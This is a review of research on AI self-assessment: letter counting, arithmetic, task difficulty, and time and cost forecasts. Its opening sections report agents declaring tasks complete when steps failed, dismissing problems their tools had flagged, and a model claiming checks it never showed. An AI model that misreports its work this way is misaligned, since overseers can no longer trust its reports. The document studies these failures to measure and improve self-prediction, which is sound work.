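| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

If Claude Opus 5.5 reports completion, the chance that it failed falls from 43% to 26%. The same report from Grok 4.7 barely changes the chance that it failed. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, respectively, and no other model did so in more than 37%.

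Faulty tests are a less likely explanation here because Zeng, Liu and Lin based both the instructions and the tests on existing material such as language specifications, and experienced engineers checked each task twice. But a step fails if even one check fails, so some of the agents that reported completion may have been nearly right.

In several cases the agent had seen the problem and dismissed it. During a long upgrade of a Python program, Fable 5.1 used a type checker that flagged 11 methods, but judged them acceptable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation required 0. The agent accepted this because the previous version of the code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

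Newer models also make mistakes when reviewing other agents' patches. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three models, including GPT-6 Sol, judged patches that 35 agents had written for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges accepted failed patches more often when fewer other agents had solved the issue. The rate of wrong acceptances was 38 to 48 percentage points higher, depending on the judge, for issues that no other agent had solved than for issues that all of them had solved.

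One explanation is that a wrong patch is harder to recognise when the issue is hard. The judges may also have been right about some of the patches that the tests rejected, because OpenAI found many faulty tests among the issues that few agents solve. Checking the rejected patches by hand would show how many were correct.

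## Letters, counting and arithmetic

Language models can fail at tasks that people find trivial, such as counting the letters in a word. A model that based its predictions on how hard people find these tasks would confidently predict success, so it needs other information to predict its failures. This makes the tasks useful for testing whether a model can predict its own performance.

### Why a model doesn't see letters

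Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which the tokenizer's designers derive from how often letter sequences appear in text.

*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) uses the example of "strawberry", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "str", "aw" and "berry". (The paper misprints "aw" as "raw".) The model receives a number for each token, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's. To know this, the model must have learned the token's spelling from other text. It can also write the word out one letter at a time and count the letters as separate tokens.

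Models learn a good deal about spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) looked inside 16 models for a signal of how often a given letter occurs in a word. In the first attempt, only two models beat a simple baseline, because longer words tended to have higher counts and so word length predicted much of the count. With words chosen to remove such shortcuts, 14 models beat the baseline with three examples in the prompt, and all 16 did with none.

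A model may hold this information without using it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 counted letters about as accurately as guessing (33%). The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer every time, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

Those models all came out in 2024, when "How many r's are in strawberry?" was a standard example of a question that models get wrong. For 2025, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, tested more than 20 models on ten kinds of task with small units of text in English, Chinese and Korean. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 65.6%, compared with 89.2% for people. The leading models were close to people at counting how often an item occurs in a text, but much worse at counting the parts of a word or character. The overall gap doesn't measure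 letter counting alone, since the benchmark also includes tasks such as recognising characters drawn as dots. (All three of o3's scores by language, from 68% to 87%, are above its overall score, so they can't cover the same tasks unless one of the figures is wrong.)

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models could correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry", but that slight changes to the question still led to errors. For example, Gemini failed when the word was given an extra r and a distracting parenthesis was added. These examples are screenshots selected because the models failed, so they can't show how often models fail. The paper also presents signs that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question. If they did, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

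### Why one pass limits multiplication

A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps of a calculation it can do, one after another, before it has to write something. Long multiplication needs more steps as the numbers get longer. Take

$$4{,}729 \times 8{,}346 = 39{,}468{,}234.$$

The last digit needs only one product, 9 × 6 = 54, which ends in 4. A rough estimate can give the first two digits, since 4,700 × 8,300 is about 39 million. The digits in the middle are harder. The school method gets the 8 in the thousands place by adding four products and a carry that depends on six more products in the columns to the right. A model that answers immediately writes the number from left to right, so it has to produce the 8 before it has written any of the digits that the school method would work out first.

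If the model writes out its working, it can use a separate pass for each small step and read earlier results from the text. The limit on a single pass therefore doesn't apply to the whole calculation, but the model still has to get every step right.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that accuracy falls quickly as the numbers get longer and the carries accumulate. Small changes to the numbers can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even when the model always picks its most probable token. A forecast based only on the number of digits would miss these differences. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 result in which models could identify the first digit of an answer but not the last. People would find the last digit far easier, so what is hard for people is again a poor guide to what is hard for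 models.

### How far current models can count

A model can also lose count of items that it sees as separate tokens. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items, usually the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. The models had no tools. Dai and Fan started with one item, increased the length step by step, and marked each answer as exactly right or wrong. They then looked for the length $\tau$ that best divides the results into two stretches with

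$$p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} > p_2,$$

where $p_1$ is the share of exact answers up to $\tau$ and $p_2$ is the share beyond it. They call $\tau$ the model's counting capacity.

Among models whose limit could be determined, the median counting capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, on a test that could go up to 3,000. The median rose only 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest release years, while the amount of text that models can take in grew about 80-fold.

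Accuracy collapsed abruptly, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to about a tenth of the capacity. For example, a model with a capacity of 100 might count reliably to 95 but fail almost every time from 105 onwards. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, and others missed the true count by a round amount. Of 47 wrong answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low.

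The capacity also depends on how the items are separated. The table shows results for seven of the models with commas and with section signs (§).

| Model | Reasoning | Capacity with commas | Capacity with section signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 370 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | on | 351 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 189 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 132 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | on | 115 | 29 |
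| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 89 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 12 | 10 |

Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%. A second run with commas gave Claude Sonnet 5 a capacity of 64 instead of 89. This variation is much too small to explain the fall to 19. Tokenization doesn't explain the fall either. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, the number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of the variation within a model.

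Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with reasoning turned on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Seven models gained more than half their capacity, and two lost more than a third. Reasoning probably doesn't help more because a written note such as "40 so far" is no use if the model can't tell which of the identical items was the fortieth. On tasks whose intermediate results have names that the model can find again, three of the models got much further than they did when counting.

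The reasoning could also make a model seem more careful than it was. In 434 of 697 failed attempts, a reader couldn't derive the final number from the reasoning shown. One model, which gave the wrong count for only 37 items, wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" but showed no working. Another abandoned its count at 93 and then gave the correct answer, 198. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so they may have left out part of the working.

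### How models describe their own arithmetic

Someone who wants to know whether a model understands its limits might ask it how it calculates. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared the description given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, with what happened inside it. They built a simplified copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret, and used it to trace how the model added 36 and 59.

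The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The model used the same internal steps in the conversation that included this question, so it hadn't switched to the school method there. But the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of sum, and Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying picture from the tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

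Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. It also describes a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the model.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why this can happen. A model produces its explanation in a separate computation after it has answered, and that computation may produce a plausible story without using whatever produced the answer.

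Claude added the numbers correctly despite giving a wrong account of its method, and a model could also predict its success at two-digit addition without being able to explain how it adds. But a description of the school method is a bad basis for a forecast. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models can state a procedure perfectly and still fail to carry it out reliably. A model that predicts success on a ten-digit multiplication because it can state the procedure may be badly overconfident.

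### Predicting its own output

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. One task is to count the tokens in a text, and another is to predict which token the model would produce in response to a prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in other situations, then tested them on the dataset. The training improved token prediction but did not consistently improve performance on the remaining tasks.

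In their main experiment, they asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" and compared the answers with what the models actually wrote. Without training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. After training on its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, given the same amount of training on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). GPT-4o was the stronger model, so general ability can't explain both results.

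Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, without telling it what had changed. The model predicted its new behaviour more accurately than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%). This suggests that it was using some current information about itself, because a stored description would have been out of date.

The most likely mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes what it would write and then extracts the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the answer depended on a longer text, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-simulation alone would not let a model predict whether its arithmetic will be correct. A model could compute in advance that it would answer 39,468,134 to the multiplication above, but this wouldn't be enough to predict that the answer is wrong, because that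 depends on the correct product. The model would also need another signal, such as how much more probability it assigns to that answer than to others.

*Lost in Context* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to count the tokens in a finished solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The solution is already in the model's context, so the prompt tests counting more than prediction. The correct count also depends on the model's own tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five. A model that learned the number from a discussion of another model could easily give the wrong count for its own tokenizer.

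### Where a model's view of its limits comes from

A model's warning that it is bad at counting letters may come from its training text, since people have written a great deal about models failing to count the r's in "strawberry". Much of that text describes models from 2024 or earlier, so the warning could be out of date. Warnings learned this way would also cover famous failures but not obscure ones, such as miscounting after the separator changes.

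Another possibility is that the model has no access to its own limits. Its forecast would then depend on other information, most likely how hard people find the task. It would be confident about counting 300 letters because any patient person can do it. The two explanations can both be true, since a model without this access could still predict well-known failures from descriptions in its training text.

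The table compares what each explanation predicts with what would happen if the forecast used information about the model's own limits.

| Forecast | Learned from text about older models | No access, judged by human difficulty | Uses the model's own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in an ordinary word | Too low if the model has improved | High | Close to its success rate |
| Counting 300 identical items | Low only if the texts mention such failures | High for every model | High only for models that can do it |
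| Commas replaced by section signs | No change | No change | Falls for Claude Sonnet 5, but not for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Tokens in a long word | The number for a widely discussed tokenizer | A guess from the word's length | The number for its own tokenizer |

The addition example suggests that models learn what to say about their methods from text. The evidence on forecasts is more mixed. In the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues described earlier, probes predicted success at simple arithmetic well, so the models' activations contain relevant information. The models' stated percentages were much worse predictors on average, although those of Llama 3.3 70B were better than the probe. A model could score that well just by knowing that larger numbers are harder, which it could have learned from text or from what people find hard.

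The claim that models have no access to their internal states is probably too strong. When Anthropic researchers inserted an activation pattern taken from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* stresses that this ability is highly unreliable. Dai and Fan's work suggests that a model can contain information it can't use. In six open models, activations in the early layers still rose with the true count after the model began miscounting, but this signal didn't reach the answer.

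Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that a model was observing itself. Binder and colleagues describe a model that correctly states "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, it could have learned this as a fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same objection to a study in which models learned to make choices using random preferences and then described those preferences fairly well. The training may have given them a stored description of what they prefer. For someone deciding whether to trust a forecast, a stored fact is just as useful as self-observation, provided it is about the current model.

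### Testing whether a model knows how far it can count

Published tests of how well current models forecast their spelling, counting or multiplication seem to be rare. Counting is a good place to start because Dai and Fan have already worked out how to measure the limit:

1. Give the model the exact counting instructions, with tools off, and ask for the longest list it would count correctly more than half the time. Also ask for its chance of success at a range of lengths, such as 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400. Don't show it a list, so that it can't count the items before giving the forecast.
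2. Measure its capacity in separate conversations, with the same reasoning setting and output limit, and compare it with the forecast. Run the measurement several times, since a single run can be off by 20 to 30%.
3. Repeat both steps with section signs instead of commas. A general belief that models count badly can't explain forecasts that fall for Claude Sonnet 5 and stay the same for Gemini 3.7 Flash.
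4. Ask other models to forecast the same model's capacity. If they do equally well, the model has shown no special knowledge of itself.

AUROC would be almost useless for scoring this test. Suppose a model always counts lists of up to 89 items correctly and always fails on longer ones, and the test has one list of each length from 1 to 200. If its forecasts fall steadily from 99% for one item to 80% for 200 items, it gets a perfect AUROC of 1, because every success has a higher forecast than every failure. But the forecasts don't show that the model starts failing at 90 items. They average 89.5%, while the model succeeds on only 44.5% of the lists, so it is overconfident by 45 percentage points.

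## Judging how difficult a task is

A "hard" task may be hard for people, for language models in general, or for the particular model about to attempt it. For example, counting 300 identical letters is easy for a patient person but beyond most models, and separating the letters with section signs instead of commas makes the task much harder for some models but not for others. To predict its own success, a model has to judge how hard the task is for itself, but when asked to rate difficulty, it may instead rate how hard people would find the task.

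How hard a task is for people can differ a lot from how hard it is for a model. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, describe the long-standing puzzle that models solve complex problems yet often fail at simpler ones. On exam questions, though, models now rarely fail where people succeed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT (a US college admission test). Of the questions in the easiest third for students, no more than 1.3% were too hard for most of the models. Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were easy enough for nine in ten models to get right. On the other tests, the figure was 22% to 32%.

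### Putting tasks and models on one scale

Item response theory, the statistics behind many exams, measures tasks and test-takers on the same scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))},$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the chance of success changes around the point where the two are equal. (Statisticians call $a$ the task's discrimination, but it isn't the discrimination that AUROC measures.) The formula that Ge and colleagues used to predict agents' results is the special case in which $a$ is always 1.

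Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and every task has an $a$ of 1.5. The model's chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or 82%, on a task of difficulty 0 and $1/(1 + e^{1.5})$, or 18%, on a task of difficulty 2. Now suppose the model estimates the difficulty of every task exactly right but estimates its ability as 3.

| Difficulty $b$ | True chance of success ($\theta = 1$) | Forecast (believes $\theta = 3$) |
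|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |

The forecasts rank the tasks perfectly by difficulty, so their AUROC is as high as if the model had known its true chances. But they average 81%, while the model solves only 39% of such tasks. A wrong belief about $\theta$ could explain much of the overconfidence that researchers have found in coding agents. It can't explain why those agents also rank tasks poorly, because poor ranking requires errors about the tasks themselves.

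The formula gives each model a single ability. If $a$ is the same for all tasks, the formula implies that the same tasks are hardest for every model, but the lists with section signs are a counterexample. A prediction based on the correct values of $b$ and $\theta$ could therefore still miss a model's peculiar weaknesses.

### Difficulty from many models' results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates task difficulty from pass-or-fail results, without asking anyone to rate it. The results come from more than a hundred models and agents on five benchmarks and cover about half of the possible pairs of model and task. The paper fits $a$, $b$ and $\theta$ together, choosing the values that best explain the results, so a task that only strong models solve gets a high $b$.

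The resulting scale has no natural unit. To give it one, Liu and colleagues used 170 tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had recorded how long each task takes a person who knows the field but not the specific task. They fitted a straight line,

$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept},$$

which accounted for 81% of the variation in log time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

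The time humans take on a task is thus a good guide to how hard models find it when the tasks range from single computer operations to AI research projects. It is less reliable within a narrower set. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, difficulty for models accounted for only 45% of the variation in human time, although 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded ones. The researchers left out challenges that no model had solved. On the exam questions, the rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was only 0.13 to 0.39.

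The effect of a mistaken $\theta$ on a forecast depends on $a$. For METR's tasks, the fitted $a$ was 3.92, so a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task one unit above its ability. For GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, $a$ was 1.10 and the chance is 25%. A model that overrates its ability by one unit would forecast 50% for either task, which is a much larger error on METR's. Some of the difference in $a$ may come from grading, because a language model graded GDPval and random grading errors would flatten the curve.

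This method needs the results of many models, so it can't assess an untried task. Someone who has only a description of the task could ask a model how long it would take a person.

### Estimating human time from a description

Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long tasks take. On SWE-bench Verified, both models' estimates fell in too narrow a range and barely distinguished among the longer tasks. On Cybench, the models ranked the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

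The Cybench prompt included each challenge's official difficulty label and typical times for easy, intermediate and hard challenges, so the models could have worked out much of the difficulty ranking from the label. The prompt also asked how long one experienced person working alone would take, whereas Cybench records the time until someone in a competition first solved the challenge. The fastest of many competitors is usually quicker than a typical expert, so the models' estimates should tend to exceed the recorded times.

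Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tests Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates against the actual time taken on 1,000 tickets from JIRA, a program that software teams use to track work. The model received each ticket's title and description. The tickets also had the developers' own estimates.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of log times |
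|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude with ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tickets by how long they would take almost as well as the developers did, though the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. In a separate test on conversations with users, rewording the prompt barely changed its estimates (correlations of 0.89 to 0.93), so its estimates are much more consistent than accurate.

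A narrow range of estimates isn't necessarily a fault. If a ticket's text reveals little about the work involved, the best estimate is close to the average for all tickets. Even an ideal estimator would then appear to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

Estimates seem to improve when the model can see the finished work, although the evidence is thin. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 read condensed records of completed coding sessions and estimated how long an engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates had a log correlation of 0.83 with 34 human estimates and were typically within a factor of two to three of them, mostly too long. METR notes that this correlation is higher than the developers' 0.67 in the JIRA test, but the two figures aren't comparable because the JIRA test compared estimates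 with measured times rather than with other people's estimates.

On the BRIDGE scale, estimating human time at two to three times its true length overstates a task's difficulty, $b$, by about 0.85 to 1.35 units. With an $a$ of 1.5, that would turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of between 12% and 22%. Overestimating human time should therefore make a model too pessimistic. If the model is still overconfident about success, it is probably overrating its own ability or not using its time estimate.

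### What students find hard

On exam questions, by contrast, models underestimate difficulty. Li and colleagues gave models questions with the correct answers and asked them to rate how hard each one was for students. The rank correlation between these ratings and real test-takers' results averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.41 for SAT maths. Newer models weren't reliably better. For example, GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, below GPT-4.1's 0.44.

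The models' ratings clustered towards the easy end and agreed more with one another than with the students' results. A second model's rating is therefore a poor check on the first, because both models may make the same mistake. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* reports a similar bias in ten models, which systematically underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question national test in Brazil.

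Li and colleagues also told models to play weak, average and strong students. Averaging the ratings from these roles with the original ones raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. But when the models answered the questions in these roles, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, so they weren't really reproducing students' difficulties. The improvement probably came from averaging out random variation in the ratings.

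The difficulty ratings also predicted the models' own mistakes poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.56 and a best of 0.67, for GPT-5. Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness", which is too strong a conclusion. The models were asked to rate difficulty for students, and their own mistakes on these exams have little to do with what students find hard, so even perfect ratings might have predicted those mistakes badly.

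### Difficulty in a model's activations

A model's activations may contain more information about difficulty than its ratings do. Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard problems are. For a US school maths competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for students. The correlation was 0.81 for programming contests, but only 0.58 for maths word problems whose difficulty labels came from the results of other language models.

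In that comparison, the problems differed as well as the kind of label. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found the same gap on identical problems, so models seem to represent difficulty for people more clearly than difficulty for themselves. However, much of the information about human difficulty is in the wording of the problems. A simple predictor that used only the words in each problem reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, not far below the probes.

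Models may contain more information about difficulty than their stated ratings show, but this is unproven. The probes' 0.88 is far above the 0.41 for stated ratings of SAT maths, but the questions were different. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on 500 problems with known difficulty. A fair test would compare stated ratings and probes on the same questions, after giving the model some examples.

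Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results picked up a weaker signal, but they predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty scores did at every reasoning setting. As the setting rose from low to high, the correlation between the probes' predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model also wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

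*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of difficulty differs substantially from its uncertainty about the next token. A model could therefore represent a problem as hard while assigning high probability to each token of its answer.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested whether other questions draw out better self-assessments than a question about confidence. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in areas such as coding, maths, science and languages. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things:

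- the effort the task required, its understanding of the task, and its ability
- the task's pleasantness, its relevance to the model's goals, and the model's self-esteem.

Effort and ability were usually the best predictors of whether the answer was correct. Averaged over models, the best rating's AUROC was 7 to 10 points higher than confidence's. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results somewhat inflates this difference. But effort also added more information to confidence than any other rating did, and it remained useful after the researchers controlled for prompt and response length.

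A question about effort may work better because, to answer it, the model has to consider how many steps the task involves and how complicated they are, and more steps mean more chances of a mistake. A question about confidence can be answered with a habitual high number. The model can also call a task demanding without saying that its answer may be wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but their results fit the first one. Asking about effort worked best on tasks that need reasoning, while asking about confidence or ability more often worked best on tasks that mainly require recalling facts. Trying to recall an obscure date takes little effort whether or not the model succeeds.

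Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. The ratings therefore don't depend on the task description alone, and they may contain some information about the model's ability $\theta$ as well as the task's difficulty $b$. But a larger model could have learned to describe tasks as easy, so the difference doesn't prove self-knowledge.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also reversed and rescaled the models' effort ratings to compare them with success rates. The rescaled ratings overestimated success less than the models' confidence ratings did. Part of this difference could come from models rating effort near the middle of the scale and confidence near the top.

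All these ratings came after the answer, so they aren't forecasts. In a smaller test on the harder tasks, six models considered their confidence or the effort required before deciding whether to answer. The table shows the percentage of answered questions they got right.

| Model | Had to answer everything | Could decline | Considered confidence first | Considered effort first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
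| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 |

Only Claude gained much from considering effort instead of confidence. For the other models, the difference was 1.2 points or less, and Llama did slightly worse. Claude's published scores imply that it also answered fewer questions, roughly 67% instead of 74%. That can't by itself explain the gain, since declining questions at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average. The evidence that asking about effort helps is therefore much stronger for checking answers than for deciding whether to attempt a task.

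## Estimating time and token cost

A task's cost depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. The user's wait also depends on how fast the model runs, information the model usually lacks. The time a person would need for the same task is a poor guide to either.

### What a model can know about time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) lists the information about time that a language model has while it writes. The model has learned from its training text how long many tasks take people, and the prompt can include the current time. But it has no information about its own speed or how much time has passed since it began its reply. An agent can check a clock by calling a tool, but it gets the time only when it makes the call.

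The time it takes to produce the same text can also vary with the hardware and network. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through an online service with network delays, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The prompt contains no information about which of these applies.

An agent's run time is roughly

$$T = \frac{N}{v} + D,$$

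where $N$ is the number of tokens it writes, $v$ is its speed in tokens per second, and $D$ is the time its tools take. Suppose an agent writes 6,000 tokens to fix a bug and the tests take 90 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, the speed of the data-centre processor, the job takes 120 + 90 = 210 seconds, or three and a half minutes. At 10 tokens per second, the speed of the consumer card, it takes 600 + 90 = 690 seconds, or eleven and a half minutes. The agent does exactly the same work in both cases. A forecast of seven minutes would be twice the true time in the first case and far too short in the second.

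Knowing which model it is wouldn't solve the problem, because some companies now offer the same model at different speeds.

### Forecasts for single replies

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code, summarising a text or solving a puzzle, and asked how long each would take. Each task took the models between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median ratio of forecast to actual time | Correlation |
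|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o often forecast tens of seconds or minutes for replies that took a few seconds. The two small open models typically forecast too little time, and their forecasts had no significant relationship with the actual times. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different correlations for these two models, which are also close to zero.)

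GPT-5's forecasts became more accurate when it reasoned for longer. Its median forecast fell from 7.8 times the actual time at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at the highest, mainly because the replies took longer and so came closer to the forecasts, not because the model got better at estimating time. Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as many tokens with reasoning on, but its forecasts didn't allow for the extra time, and its median ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

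A model that can't estimate its own speed might still predict which of two tasks will take longer. On randomly chosen pairs, the models were almost always right, but these pairs were easy because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore built 26 harder pairs. In 11 of them, the task that sounded harder was quicker. For example, a task involving a legal document took 9.2 seconds, while an easier-sounding one about an analogy took 19.7 seconds. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs.

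If GPT-5 had been guessing, it would have got two or fewer of these pairs right only 3.3% of the time. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how hard a task sounds. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The other three models scored 45% to 55% on these pairs, about what guessing would give. If all four models were guessing, there would be a 12% chance that at least one got two or fewer right. In several pairs, the two times also differed by less than a second.

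Garikaparthi also tested six tasks that required tools. GPT-5 took 41 to 75 seconds on each but had predicted it would take about 6 to 26 times as long. The paper calls errors of 5 to 10 times typical of agents, but this doesn't fit GPT-4o. Four of its six runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which looks like a time limit. Its forecasts for those runs were between 0.4 and 2 times the actual time.

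### Forecasts by current agents

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects that can take an agent hours. Each agent predicted how many minutes it would need for each task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median run time (minutes) | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to run time | Typical miss |
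|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 13 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 10 | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 83% | about 3 | 3.8× |

The typical miss is the geometric mean of the factors by which forecasts are wrong in either direction, so forecasts of half and twice the run time both count as 2×. The average ratio is also a geometric mean.

All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol typically finished in less than half of Fable's time. This suggests that the forecasts depended more on the tasks than on which agent was going to do them. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would improve them considerably. The same kind of correction would help Fable little, because its forecasts were only slightly too high on average but were still typically off by a factor of 2.6.

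To see whether forecasts follow run times, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

$$\log \hat T = \alpha + \beta \log T,$$

where $\hat T$ is the forecast and $T$ is the run time. If the slope $\beta$ is 0, the forecast doesn't change with the run time. If it is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. The slope was 0.89 for Fable (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.99), 0.89 for Sol (0.78 to 1.01) and 1.12 for Astra (0.97 to 1.29). At a slope of 0.89, a tenfold increase in run time raises the forecast by a factor of 7.8.

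These slopes are close to ideal, but a good slope is easier to get with a mixture of tasks, because an agent only has to recognise that an exam question is quicker than a research project. An earlier study by the same researchers used a single kind of task, in which the agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The slopes were only 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, because both models forecast about an hour and a half for most of the programs.

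Opus 4.8 nevertheless looked well calibrated. Its runs lasted 85 minutes on average, close to its usual forecast, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the run time. GPT-5.5 had the same forecasting habit, but its runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so only 1% of its forecasts were that close. The earlier study used older models and asked for the forecast at the start of the work itself, so the range of tasks may not be the only reason for the lower slopes.

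Letting agents investigate first didn't reliably improve their forecasts. In a follow-up on the same programs, Opus 5 and Sol forecast from the task alone, then with the documentation, then with access to a sandbox. Neither became better calibrated, and Sol's forecasts grew longer as it received more information.

### Estimating time after the work

Agents estimate how long a task takes much better after finishing it than before starting, because the record of their work contains clues. Test programs print how long they ran, file listings show dates and times, and logs contain timestamps.

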